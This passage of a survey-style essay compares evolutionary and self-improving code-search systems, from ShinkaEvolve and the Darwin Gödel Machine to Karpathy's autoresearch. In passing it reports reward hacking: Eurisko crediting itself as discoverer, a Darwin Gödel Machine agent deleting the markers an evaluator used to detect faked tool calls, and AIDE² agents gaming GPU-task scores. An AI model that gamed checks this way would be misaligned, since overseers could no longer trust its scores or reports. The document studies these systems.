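The simple methods also took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because they can generate many programs at once. Both beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming-contest problems, where each method wrote 50 programs. Sequential sampling beat AIDE, a search system built for machine-learning competitions, in six of ten such competitions. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per mathematical problem, so some of those results may be due to luck, but the pattern is similar in the other tests.

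Xu and colleagues gave every method a budget of 600,000 tokens, worth about four dollars, for each of 40 programming-contest problems. Tokens are the pieces of text that models read and write, and companies charge for them. All methods used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers had to adapt ShinkaEvolve so that it counted every token and started from only the problem statement. They put most of their predictions and comparisons on record before the runs began.

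| Method | How it works | Programs tested per problem | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted ShinkaEvolve | edits programs from an archive | 27 | 1,402 |
| Best-of-N | writes new programs, never revises | 96 | 1,426 |
| AIDE | builds a tree from the best programs | 47 | 1,429 |
| Sequential refinement | revises one program throughout | 36 | 1,458 |
| FlashEvolve | makes short series of revisions, often from the best program so far | 41 | 1,542 |
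| Independent refinement | makes short series of revisions, each from scratch | 54 | 1,560 |

Independent refinement beat the adapted ShinkaEvolve by 158 points. The difference between independent refinement and FlashEvolve, the researchers' own system, was small enough to be chance. In another batch, which used a slightly different scoring rule, an adapted version of OpenEvolve (an open-source system modeled on AlphaEvolve) scored 207 points below independent refinement.

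Programs from the archive filled almost half of each ShinkaEvolve prompt, which increased token use. The method used about 22,000 tokens per program tested, twice as many as independent refinement. Token use explains only part of the gap, because with double the token budget, the adapted ShinkaEvolve tested more programs than FlashEvolve had at the original budget and still scored 108 points lower.

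Refinement is also a form of evolutionary search. It varies a program, scores the result and keeps the better version, much as the Berlin students did with one parent and one offspring. So these results don't show that selection is useless. Best-of-N tested the most programs but never revised any, and it scored 133 points below independent refinement. The large archive was not worth the resources it used, just as a whole population did worse than a simple hill-climber on the Royal Road.

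The evidence against archives comes from tests of adapted versions of two systems, run on a small budget with a single model. Xu and colleagues tested only the methods without large archives on two other models, and most of the differences among those methods were too small to distinguish from chance.

### What changes during a run

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined the programs that such searches produce along the way. It used recordings of 121 runs of 100 rounds each, covering four systems, five language models and 16 tasks, six of them mathematical and ten from programming contests.

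A typical winning program was only six edits away from the starting program on the mathematical tasks and four on the contest tasks. Most of the 100 rounds went into branches that did not lead to the winner. In Avida, by comparison, the traced line of descent took 111 genetic changes to reach EQU. A model's edit can change much more at once than a mutation, so a search may need only a few good edits, but having so few also leaves less room for small gains to build up.

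In a typical run, about 30 percent of the lines that the model added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. This share rose during 118 of the 121 runs. The usual gap between deletion and return was only five rounds, which suggests that the searches often went back and forth between the same few options, although restoring a line can be the right way to undo a failed experiment. Fatigue won't stop a machine from repeating earlier attempts, so it needs a record of what it has already tried.

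Another language model sorted the edits into nine types. The most common was changing a constant, such as a step size or a limit. Edits that changed a program's structure or made it more efficient were rarer but more likely to raise the score.

To see how much the search gained from adjusting constants, Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and changed only the constants. They used Bayesian optimization, which uses past results to choose the next values to try, with only 24 evaluations per program. Tuning improved 22 of 36 programs. It also matched or beat the best score from the whole run for 13 of the 15 programs where they made that comparison. In one case, tuning raised the score to 0.886, while 100 rounds of evolution had reached 0.521.

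So on these tasks, ordinary tuning could have replaced much of the later search, but not the early part, because evolution produced the programs to be tuned.

The researchers also took 36 programs that had set a new best score and gave a model the prompt that had produced each one ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs typically reached about 76 percent of the original score. Much of the gain therefore came from the model and the contents of the prompt, and less came from luck than would with random mutation.

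On the contest tasks, programs with high scores were not always better. The search used only the public tests, but the contest organisers judged entries on private ones. When Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the programs on the private tests, they found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30 percent of their problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve's result gained 1,606 rating points, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen.

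### How people set up the search

When methods perform about equally well, how the problem is set up can matter more than the choice of method. Gideoni and colleagues restated the uncertainty inequality to make it easier to optimize and to allow a larger class of functions. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods then reached 0.3482. This improved on the earlier record by about twenty times as much as AlphaEvolve had by searching the original version.

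Results also depend on the prompt, so a system can seem efficient because its prompt contains part of the answer. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes expert hints, such as placing larger circles near the center. It found its best known packing in all three runs with these hints, but in one of three with a plain description of the problem.

Other users of AlphaEvolve describe the same dependence. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), by Terence Tao and three colleagues, applied it to 67 problems. Gideoni and colleagues report that Tao's team noted that a good formulation or a hint about a theorem could decide whether a search improved a bound or got stuck. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. People still do much of the work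 of framing the problems that these systems search.

Noisy evaluators also caused a problem when Gideoni and colleagues searched for agent scaffolds, the code, prompts and tools around a language model that turn it into an agent. In this test, each scaffold arranged several calls to a small model to solve questions from a mathematics competition. Testing a scaffold can cost one to ten dollars, so researchers usually score it on only about 100 answers, including repeats. With so few answers, the highest score is often due to luck.

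The winners' accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points on new questions. The new questions were probably harder, but a simple human-designed scaffold lost only about five points and beat every scaffold that the searches had selected. It asks the model the same question five or ten times and takes the most common answer. When the researchers tested the winners again more thoroughly, ShinkaEvolve's had a 49 percent chance of beating the one from independent sampling. Retesting only the most promising scaffolds before choosing a winner fixed much of the problem. Independent sampling then found a scaffold about as good as taking the most common of ten answers.

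### Random mutation on the same task

All of these comparisons keep the language model in the search. Cruz-Benito and colleagues at IBM removed it in their study of quantum error-correcting codes. Such a code spreads *k* units of quantum information, called logical qubits, over a larger number of physical qubits. Its distance *d* is the smallest number of errors that can corrupt the information undetected. A code with distance 2 can detect a single error but can't correct it, so useful codes need a high *d* as well as a high *k*.

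Language models evolved Python programs that generate such codes. The researchers then ran a genetic algorithm on the same kind of program, using blind changes such as altering a number or copying, deleting or reordering blocks of the program. They compared the searches by adding up the highest *k* each found for eight code layouts.

| Search | Evaluations | Total of the highest *k* |
|---|---|---|
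| Random codes | 80,000 | 299 |
| Genetic algorithm on the codes themselves | 80,000 | 703 |
| Genetic algorithm on programs | 14,000 | 1,037 |
| Language model on programs | 213,000 | 704 |

The genetic algorithm that worked on programs beat the language model by 47 percent with a fifteenth of the evaluations. However, all its codes had a distance of 2 or less, so they can't correct errors. The language model's search found codes with distances up to 12.

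This is weaker evidence for the language model than it seems. The genetic algorithm maximized a score that contained no information about distance. The language model's search included distance in its score, although the estimates were up to 12 times too high for some codes. A fair test would give both searches the same accurate score and the same budget.

The language model's most successful edit has a similar weakness. After the best code so far turned out to have its two variables in separate formulas, the model rewrote a program to concentrate on codes of that form. This raised the score by 40 percent. Cruz-Benito and colleagues say that blind changes to numbers and blocks could not have introduced such a strategy. But when they calculated the exact distances, they found that every code of this type had a distance of only 2 or 4, so the score was misleading even though the edit reflected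 real mathematical insight.

The third of five campaigns also stalled, with a single improvement of 1.2 percent in roughly the last 275 of its 500 rounds. The researchers later attributed this to a local optimum, since unreliable distance estimates meant the score effectively measured only *k*. The fourth campaign found 45 more codes after people had improved the evaluator and widened the range of codes, and the fifth found 368 of a different kind. The project cost about $400 and found 465 distinct codes.

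### The case for the full loop

Novikov and colleagues removed one component of AlphaEvolve at a time and tested it on matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem (how many equal spheres can touch a central one). Results got worse without evolution, when every edit started from the original program. They also got worse without the background material in the prompt or without the stronger language model. *CodeEvolve* (2025), on an open-source system, reports a similar test with a smaller model. The full method did better on average than a simplified evolutionary search and than repeated sampling from the original prompt. On the 26-circle problem, the simplified search needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the full method.

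These tests support building on earlier programs. They are less informative about whether a system needs an elaborate archive, because they didn't include refinement or sequential sampling, which are simpler and also build on earlier programs.

The limited budgets are a stronger reason to be cautious about the negative results. Independent sampling finds new bests less often as it continues, so a method that builds on its successes can start slowly and still overtake it. The adapted ShinkaEvolve gained another 54 points when Xu and colleagues doubled its budget. On the kissing number problem, no method in the $20 comparison got beyond 438 spheres, while AlphaEvolve reached 593, probably with a much larger budget and more expert knowledge in its setup.

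Gideoni and colleagues expect their findings to hold for larger budgets. They cite later work by Tsoukalas and colleagues, who spent hundreds of dollars per experiment on searches for mathematical proofs and found a very simple method competitive with AlphaEvolve. No comparable test covers the largest searches AlphaEvolve can run, which use 100 hours of computing for each of thousands of candidates.

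Newer systems also reportedly need fewer trials. ShinkaEvolve reached its circle-packing result in 150 generations for about $12, partly by rejecting programs too similar to earlier ones, although its prompt contained the expert hints. Xu and colleagues list published results obtained with an inexpensive model for at most $5 per problem. The best is a score of 1,790, on a ten-problem subset where their own methods scored between 1,480 and 1,566 under the same limits. The agent that achieved it had its code rewritten by a stronger model over 85 rounds, and the $5 does not include the cost of the rewriting.

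## Search applied to the searcher

The best of those low-cost results came from an agent whose code another model had rewritten, so part of the search was for a better program to find the answer, rather than for the answer itself. The part of the program that a search can change ranges from a single number in the oldest systems to nearly everything except the language model and the final score in the newest.

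### Step sizes that evolve

Evolution strategies can evolve the size of their own mutations. Besides its variables, each candidate carries a number *σ* that sets how far its offspring may move. An offspring first changes *σ* and then uses the new value to change the variables:

new *σ* = old *σ* × exp(*τ* × *r*)

new variables = old variables + new *σ* × random noise

Here *r* is a random number from a bell curve and *τ* is a constant. With *τ* = 0.1, the step size typically changes by about 10 percent. The fitness function never scores *σ* itself, but candidates with a suitable step size tend to have better offspring, which inherit it.

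Rechenberg's early version drifted toward small steps, probably because a tiny step improves the score almost half the time, though only slightly, while a longer step fails more often. Schwefel's redesign produced many offspring and kept the best. It discarded all the parents, even those that had scored higher, so a lucky parent with a bad step size could no longer stay in the population.

Suppose the landscape is a smooth bowl with 100 variables. A search with a fixed step size approaches the bottom until its steps are too long and nearly all of them overshoot. If the step size is always ideal for the distance, a strategy with one parent and one offspring halves its distance from the bottom about every 340 trials. Adjusting the searcher this way keeps progress from stalling, but each halving takes as many trials as the last. The search doesn't change the programmer's rule for adjusting the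 step size, *σ*.

### Eurisko

Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford around 1980, could change much more of itself. It stored its heuristics, rules of thumb such as "if a function is interesting, examine its extreme cases", in the same form as the concepts they applied to, so a heuristic could rewrite other heuristics or itself. In 1981 a fleet that Eurisko had helped design won the national tournament of a space-war game, and another won in 1982 under changed rules. Lenat ran the program at night and weeded out the poor results in the morning, and he credited himself with about 60 percent of the first win.

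He had built Eurisko because its predecessor, AM, started from simple ideas about sets and got as far as prime numbers, but then found less and less. Lenat and John Seely Brown (1984) explained both the success and the decline in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. AM stored concepts as short programs in the language Lisp, and small changes to short Lisp programs often give meaningful mathematics. One such program checked whether two lists were equal by comparing them element by element. If the comparison of elements is removed, the program checks only whether the lists have the same length, which is close to the idea of a number. As AM moved away from its starting point, its definitions grew longer, and random changes to them rarely produced anything meaningful.

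Lenat met the same obstacle when he tried to evolve heuristics, because each was a long piece of Lisp that almost any mutation ruined. He divided them into many small labelled parts, so that changing one part often gave another sensible rule. He had to restore by hand Altenberg's condition that good parents must be likely to have better offspring, and Eurisko's progress faded too. He came to think that such programs lacked knowledge, and in 1984 he started Cyc, a project to enter common sense into a computer by hand.

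Eurisko also gamed its own scoring. One new heuristic quickly reached nearly the highest possible value by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable conjecture appeared. The heuristics could edit any safeguard written in the same code, so Lenat prevented them from modifying a small part of the program.

### Proof and testing

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, which could rewrite all of its code, including the part that decides on rewrites. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its program, its surroundings and the utility it should maximize. One part of the program searches for proofs, and the machine makes a rewrite only after proving that switching now has higher expected utility than keeping the present program, which would go on looking for something better. The machine therefore rejects a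 small gain that is expected to block a larger one.

Provable improvements are hard to find. Even the effect of giving a programming agent an extra testing tool depends on how its language model responds, and no axioms describe that. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a feasible version as out of reach before powerful language-model agents arrived, and the best-known systems built on such agents replace proof with testing.

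A test takes far less work than a proof but can mislead. If an agent solves half of 60 tasks, chance alone gives its score a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so the test will often miss a real gain of three points or show one that doesn't exist. A system that accepts any change that tests well can also get stuck at a local optimum.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, combined testing with an archive. Their system evolves coding agents, programs that use a language model to read, write and run code. An agent's own scaffold is also code, so an agent can edit it. The first agent had just two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. Each round then works as follows:

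1. Choose a parent from the archive.
2. Give the parent's logs from a failed task to a separate language model, which proposes one general improvement.
3. Have the parent make that change to a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new agent on 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, test it on 50 more, and give the strongest agents another 140.
5. Add the new agent to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

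The choice of parent favors agents that score well and have few working offspring:

weight = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−10(*a* − 0.5)</sup>) × 1/(1 + *c*)

Here *a* is the share of tasks an agent solves and *c* is the number of its offspring that can edit code. An agent that solves 50 percent and has four such offspring gets a weight of 0.1. One that solves 40 percent and has none gets 0.27, and one that solves 20 percent and has none gets 0.05. If these three made up the whole archive, the search would choose them 24, 65 and 11 percent of the time.

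The researchers ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, which consists of real problem reports from open-source Python projects, the share solved by the best agent rose from 20 to 50 percent. This was close to the 51 percent solved by the best independently checked open-source agent designed by people. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 percent on the tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full benchmark, so part of the larger gain was overfitting or luck.

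Many of the changes would be familiar to programmers. Agents learned to view part of a file, to replace one piece of text instead of rewriting the whole file, and to attempt a task several times and have a model pick the best attempt. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents.

To measure what each part contributed, Zhang and colleagues removed one at a time.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
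|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edit the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, always edit the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive mattered most. Without it, scores hardly rose, because one bad edit damaged the agent that had to make the next one. The second row is the most informative about recursion because the editor there never improved. The SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system, so ordinary search with a fixed editor could account for nearly two thirds of the gain.

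The budgets weren't equal either. A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the version with a fixed editor cost about $10,000. The full system gained 1.4 points per thousand dollars and the fixed editor 1.9. This ratio somewhat understates the full system's performance, since later points are harder to gain and the fixed editor's progress had tapered off early. Still, the results don't show whether a fixed editor would have done as well if the same money had been spent on more rounds or several restarts.

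Some of the improvements carried over to other models and tasks. When the researchers replaced the language model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent solved 59.5 percent of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19 percent for the first agent. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also doubled the first agent's score on Polyglot, to 28.9 percent. The agent evolved on Polyglot transferred less well. It raised the SWE-bench score from 20 to 24.5 percent, and with two Claude models in place of the original one, it gained only about one point on Polyglot. Much of what it had evolved probably made up for weaknesses in the original model.

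In a separate experiment, the researchers asked the system to fix a fault in which the model wrote out a made-up tool call and its results instead of using the tool. The evaluator added markers to the log whenever an agent really used a tool, then checked the model's own text for those markers, which would show that it was imitating a tool call. One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two changes by removing the markers, which left the fault in place but made it undetectable to the evaluator. An agent that made real progress on the fault scored 1.67. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, which gamed the evaluation more often when they could see it.

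The search did not change the language model, the benchmark, the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, or the step that turned a failed task into a proposed improvement. The design is based on the assumption that an agent that gets better at coding tasks also gets better at editing itself. This is plausible for coding, but there is no reason to expect an agent evolved to write poetry to become a better programmer.

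### Opening more of the loop

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, an early successor, changed how the search rates a parent. It pools the results of an agent and all its descendants, because an agent's own score is a poor guide to how well its descendants will do. Suppose one agent solves 30 of 60 tasks and its descendants solve 40 of 200, while another solves 24 of 60 and its descendants solve 110 of 200. The first agent has the higher score, but its pooled success rate is 27 percent and the second's is 52 percent, so the search is more likely to build on the second.

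*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which shares some researchers with the Darwin Gödel Machine, made the editing procedure editable. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that solves tasks and another that rewrites agents and can rewrite itself. The method therefore doesn't require skill at the task to be the same as skill at editing agents. In one test, agents predicted whether conferences had accepted research papers. On new papers, the original Darwin Gödel Machine scored 0, a version that people had adapted to the task scored 0.59, and hyperagents scored 0.71, although the difference between the last two could be chance. The starting agent had also scored 0 because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so some of the improvement came from learning the format.

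On coding, hyperagents did about as well as the older design, which already suited the task. Some of them added a record of which changes had helped and a memory of past mistakes and plans. One hyperagent noted in its memory that an earlier correction had gone too far and made the agent accept 94 percent of papers.

In *Hyperagents*, the evaluator stayed fixed. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the evaluator change as well. Its archive holds both agents that do a task and agents that judge the results. The search runs in periods, and one judge stays frozen during each period so that all the scores are comparable. At the end of a period, a new judge can take over if it does better on a fixed set of examples with known answers. The system then erases every score that depended on the old judge.

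They tested this on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort. The model alone solved 68.8 percent of the held-out tasks. A search scored only by the benchmark's tests raised this to 75.0 percent, and one that added an evolving code reviewer raised it to 82.1 percent.

The method matters more for work that has no automatic test. Judges evolved against a fixed standard accepted machine-written research papers up to 1.9 times as often as human ones. Iacob and colleagues rewarded new judges for rejecting the machine-written papers that earlier judges had accepted, and got a judge that treated both kinds about equally. Evolved paper-writing agents then had 40.5 percent of their papers accepted by a panel of four AI reviewers, up from 21.8 percent. But one of those reviewers came from the same search, and the strictest reviewer accepted only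 5 percent. In proof writing, the best evolved agent scored slightly higher on average than a human-designed pipeline, but the advantage disappeared when the search's own grader was left off the panel.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents AIDE², which evolves agents that do AI research tasks such as training models and improving algorithms. An outer agent rewrites an inner agent's code, including its search strategy and memory. The new version then works on a set of tasks with a fixed budget in dollars and is graded on data it never sees. In eight days the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, raising the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that the company behind AIDE² had spent two years developing scored 0.749. On four other benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, the final agent matched or beat the company's.

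Seven successive improvements are less impressive than they seem, because a hundred independent draws would give about 4.2 new bests after the first draw, by the formula for records. Two other complete runs accepted two and four rewrites, which brings the average over the three runs to 4.3, close to that figure. The timing in the main run does suggest that gains built on one another, since five of its seven improvements came from step 28 onward, where independent draws would have given about 1.3. Stronger evidence is that the gains held up on tasks not used in the selection.

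The largest changes were to the search. The original agent always worked on its best solution and put its whole history into most prompts. The evolved agent divided its effort among five styles of solution, restarted its best solution in a new style every five steps, and summarized its history, which made its prompts 7 to 50 times shorter. On a separate set of tasks for graphics processors, it gamed its scores in 32 percent of cases instead of 55, although selection had not rewarded this. Another addition, meant to guard against lucky scores, never changed a choice in the held-out runs.

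An agent can also rewrite its search in the middle of a task. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent as the first to do this for software problems, mostly by making itself new tools. In *Organon*, Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the agent revise almost everything, including how it chooses parents, which candidates survive, how it measures progress, what it remembers, and how it revises itself. The official evaluator and a limit of 100 candidates per task stayed fixed.

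Organon made between 2 and 22 revisions on each of 21 tasks. It had the highest score on all ten programming-contest problems, and its average score on them was 20.5 percent higher than that of EvoX, a system that evolves a smaller set of its search rules. It also won on three of four tasks with graphics processors, but on only one of three mathematical problems. On one contest problem, a revision accidentally reversed the survival rule, so the search kept the five worst candidates. The agent noticed, corrected the rule and restored a discarded candidate, from which the winner descended.

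These results don't show how much the revisions contributed. All the methods had the same number of candidates, but Organon could spend extra computation studying its own search. On 14 of the 21 tasks, at least 70 percent of the improvement came after the first revision. But that revision typically came after four of the hundred candidates, so most of the improvement would have come later in any case. Ahmed and colleagues leave repeating the runs and removing individual revisions to future work.

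None of these searches retrained the language model its agents used. AlphaEvolve affected its model only indirectly, by shortening Gemini's training.

### Whether better searchers improve faster

A rising score is not enough to show recursive self-improvement, since a fixed editor can also produce one. In AIDE²'s main run, for example, the inner agent improved, but the company's own agent wrote every rewrite and never changed. The test is to have the old and improved editors each work on the same starting agent, with the same amount of computation, and see which produces the larger gain on new tasks.

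Acceleration requires more than passing this test once. Suppose the first new editor gains 5 points, and each later one gains *r* times as much as the one before for the same computation. If *r* is 0.8, the total gain can't exceed 5/(1 − 0.8) = 25 points, however long the machine runs. If *r* is 1, progress is steady. Progress accelerates only if *r* stays above 1.

A few experiments come close to the basic test. *Hyperagents* froze editors that had evolved on paper review and robot control, then had them improve agents that grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Srikanth and colleagues put an agent from step 47 of their run in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the company's agent, which it replaced. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Escher-Loop*, evolved prompts that tell a language model how to improve programs, and let those prompts rewrite one another. They then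 froze the best prompt and compared it with the hand-written one in OpenEvolve.

| Improved editor | Compared with | Budget for each | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen hyperagent editor | the original editor, frozen | 50 rounds | gain of 0.63 against 0 |
| Hyperagent that goes on editing itself | the original, also editing itself | 200 rounds | score of 0.64 against 0.61 |
| AIDE² agent from step 47 | the company's agent | 50 rewrites, three runs | grade of 0.780 against 0.782 |
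| Frozen Escher-Loop prompt | OpenEvolve's prompt | 10 million tokens | often better on two problems, worse on a third |

The first row is the best evidence that a system can learn to improve agents in general. Moving only the editor to the new task gave nearly the whole benefit (0.62), while moving only the task-solving part gave 0.10. But the starting agents scored zero because they gave their grades in the wrong format, and a human-designed grader scored 0.67. The second row suggests that the benefit was mostly a head start. After 200 rounds, the original system had almost caught up, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

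In the AIDE² test, the evolved agent approached its final level after about 20 rewrites and the company's agent after about 40, so the evolved agent may have searched faster. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because each agent had only three runs. Still, the test suggests that an agent evolved in a few days can run the loop about as well as one that took people two years to develop.

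Escher-Loop comes closest to comparing methods at equal computation because it counts tokens. Its full system, whose prompts kept evolving, reached a higher peak than OpenEvolve on all three problems, and the version with a frozen prompt never exceeded the full system's peak. Liu and colleagues attribute this advantage to prompts that keep adapting as the programs change. The evolving step size helps in a similar way, by readjusting to each stage of the search.

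*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey from September, concludes that existing systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but that they "do not yet establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement". Later work hasn't overturned this conclusion. The November version of *Hyperagents* includes the separate tests of editor and task-solver but states that its results don't establish self-acceleration. Organon's evaluation compares it with other systems, not with a frozen version of itself.

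Another paper from November suggests that letting a system change more of itself can do harm. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) gave coding agents short statements of values and had them improve their programs over 15 sessions. Agents told to prefer bold changes did better than agents with no stated values, and agents told to be cautious did worse. When the agents could revise the statements themselves, the differences shrank, and those that started with the best values did worse than before.

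The decisive experiment is expensive because every data point is a complete run of a self-improving system. Ten runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench and ten with a fixed editor would cost about $320,000 at the 2025 figures, not counting any adjustment to match the two budgets. Those runs would test only one step from an old editor to a new one. To estimate whether *r* stays above 1, researchers would have to repeat the comparison for each later editor.

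## Machines left to experiment for days and weeks

An agent that changes a small model's training code is much cheaper to study than one that rewrites itself, and several researchers have let such agents work for days or weeks. The agent picks each experiment on its own, runs it, and keeps or discards the change. If not tiring were enough for steady progress, the agent would keep finding improvements at a useful rate throughout the run.

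### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's AI work, released a program called autoresearch. According to Verdent, a company that makes coding agents, the program gives a coding agent one file of about 630 lines that trains a small language model. The agent reads the code, makes a change, and trains the model for exactly five minutes. The score is the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. If the score improves, the agent saves the change, and otherwise it restores the previous version. The agent may not edit a second file, which holds the data and the scoring code.

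The instructions are a page of plain English. Since the human might be asleep, they tell the agent to continue until somebody stops it: "do NOT pause to ask the human if you should continue".

In one overnight session, the agent ran 126 experiments and lowered the score by 2.8 percent, from 0.9979 to 0.9697, according to VentureBeat. Karpathy then left it running for two days. Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, reports that it ran about 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Together, these improvements cut the training time of a larger model by 11 percent, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

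Only about one experiment in 35 helped, and people find such work too dull to do by hand. Karpathy had thought the code was already well tuned, but the agent found oversights he had missed, such as a missing scaling factor in the model's attention mechanism. The improvements seem to have built on one another, since 700 independent tries would be expected to produce only about six new bests after the first.

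Others soon reported similar results. Tobias Lütke, the head of the e-commerce company Shopify, used a variant of autoresearch on Liquid, a template engine he created in 2005. Willison (2026) reports that Liquid now processes templates 53 percent faster. VentureBeat also describes a network of 35 agents that "rediscovered" in 17 hours several techniques that had taken human researchers nearly eight years. But the agents' training data almost certainly included descriptions of those techniques, so the result is weak evidence of how fast they could have found them without that knowledge.

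Kahn points out that the agent was tuning a different, much smaller model rather than itself. None of the 20 improvements made it a better experimenter. Karpathy expects the large AI companies to use the same approach, with many agents tuning small models together and then moving the most promising ideas up to larger and larger ones. Human contributions would be optional.

### Checking the gains

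A commenter asked Karpathy whether so many experiments would eventually "spoil" the validation set, the unseen text used for scoring, by letting the agent overfit to it. The speed-up on a larger model is partly reassuring, because a change that only exploited quirks in one small model's score would be unlikely to help another model.

Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, built stricter checks into a similar loop that develops control programs for spacecraft. They measured how much the score varied when only the random starting values changed, reran the best version with fresh values, and removed the agent's edits one at a time to see which mattered. On both of their test problems, the agent's best version beat the baseline by many times the random variation. On one of them, docking while avoiding a forbidden zone, random search over the same settings found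 no version that worked. They warn that without such checks, faster experimentation by an agent only increases the risk of mistaking noise for progress.

### Why keep-or-discard is hill-climbing

Autoresearch keeps a change only if it immediately improves the score, which is almost the same rule the Berlin students used in 1964. The language model proposes far better changes than random mutation does, but the method is still greedy hill-climbing.

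Suppose a model trains well with small batches of data and a low learning rate, and even better with large batches and a high learning rate, but changing either setting alone makes its score worse. An agent that tests one change at a time and keeps only improvements will reject both changes, however long it runs. To find the better combination, it has to make both changes in the same experiment.

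A language model can make two changes at once, but some experiment loops don't allow it. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) limited their agent to one change per experiment so that the cause of each result would be clear. They note that their loop also prevented the agent from keeping several designs at once, returning to an earlier version, or combining two ideas that had each failed alone.

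In *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) examined 21 automated research systems and found that 17 used a single score to decide what to keep or pursue. Not all 17 are simple hill-climbers. One of them, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, can return to older agents.

### Older search methods on the same task

Some critics complained that autoresearch had reinvented AutoML, the automated tuning of machine-learning systems, which companies have used for years. Karpathy replied that one older method, the automated design of neural networks, was "totally useless by comparison" because his agent can write any code and learns from previous experiments.

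Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues tested this kind of claim on Karpathy's own task in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026). They extracted 14 settings from his training file, such as network depth and several learning rates, and gave nine methods 24 hours of training time each, with three runs per method. The classical methods included TPE, which uses past results to estimate which settings are promising, and CMA-ES, which descends from the Berlin evolution strategy and adapts the size and direction of its mutations. They also combined CMA-ES with a language model, which received the algorithm's internal state and made 30 percent of the proposals. All methods started from a score of about 0.991.

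| Method | Best score (lower is better) | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 17% |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 editing the code | 0.9770 | 5% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-27B editing the code | 0.9814 | 12% |
| Random settings | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-27B choosing the 14 settings | 0.9904 | 1% |

The difference between TPE and Opus was far smaller than the variation between runs, so the two were effectively tied. The smaller Qwen model, restricted to the 14 settings, did worse than random choice. Its almost 300 trials differed very little from one another.

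Combining CMA-ES with a language model, Qwen, worked best when Qwen made fewer than half the proposals. When it made 80 percent of them, the score was 0.9902, worse than CMA-ES alone. Qwen added knowledge of neural networks that CMA-ES could not learn from scores, while CMA-ES kept an exact record of where the search had been.

The comparison covered only one task, and its language models dated from early 2026 and had no tools for looking things up. People also had to choose the ranges for the classical methods' settings. Still, the result shows that classical algorithms, which can also run without rest, can achieve much of what autoresearch does in a day.

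### Ten thousand experiments in 27 days

In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, Li (2026) had two agents, based on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, design systems that recognize collisions in dashcam videos. The agents ran 10,469 experiments on 16 graphics processors in 27 days. The systems were scored on average precision, where 1 is perfect.

Much of the improvement came from fixing four bugs in the surrounding software. One made the evaluator use the wrong split of the data, which contaminated the test for 8,730 experiments. Another made the training code ignore the choice of loss function (the measure of error that training tries to reduce), and a third made it ignore a setting for combining video frames, so the agents had been comparing options that had no effect. The best score was 0.848 before the first fix and 0.925 after the last, two days later. According to Li, the agents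 could write experiment settings but couldn't check that the code applied them, and people had to find the bugs.

Li then looked only at the 3,003 experiments after the last fix and fitted a power law to the best score so far:

best score after *N* experiments = *a* − *b* × *N*<sup>−*c*</sup>

Here *a* is the ceiling that the search approaches, *b* sets the initial gap, and *c* determines how fast the gap closes. The fit gave *c* = 0.11. To halve the remaining gap, *N* has to grow by a factor of 2<sup>1/0.11</sup>, or about 545. Starting from 3,003 experiments, *N* would have to reach 1.6 million, which would take more than eleven years at the campaign's average pace. On this curve, a machine that works around the clock ends up with a gap only 15 percent smaller than one that works a full-time employee's hours.

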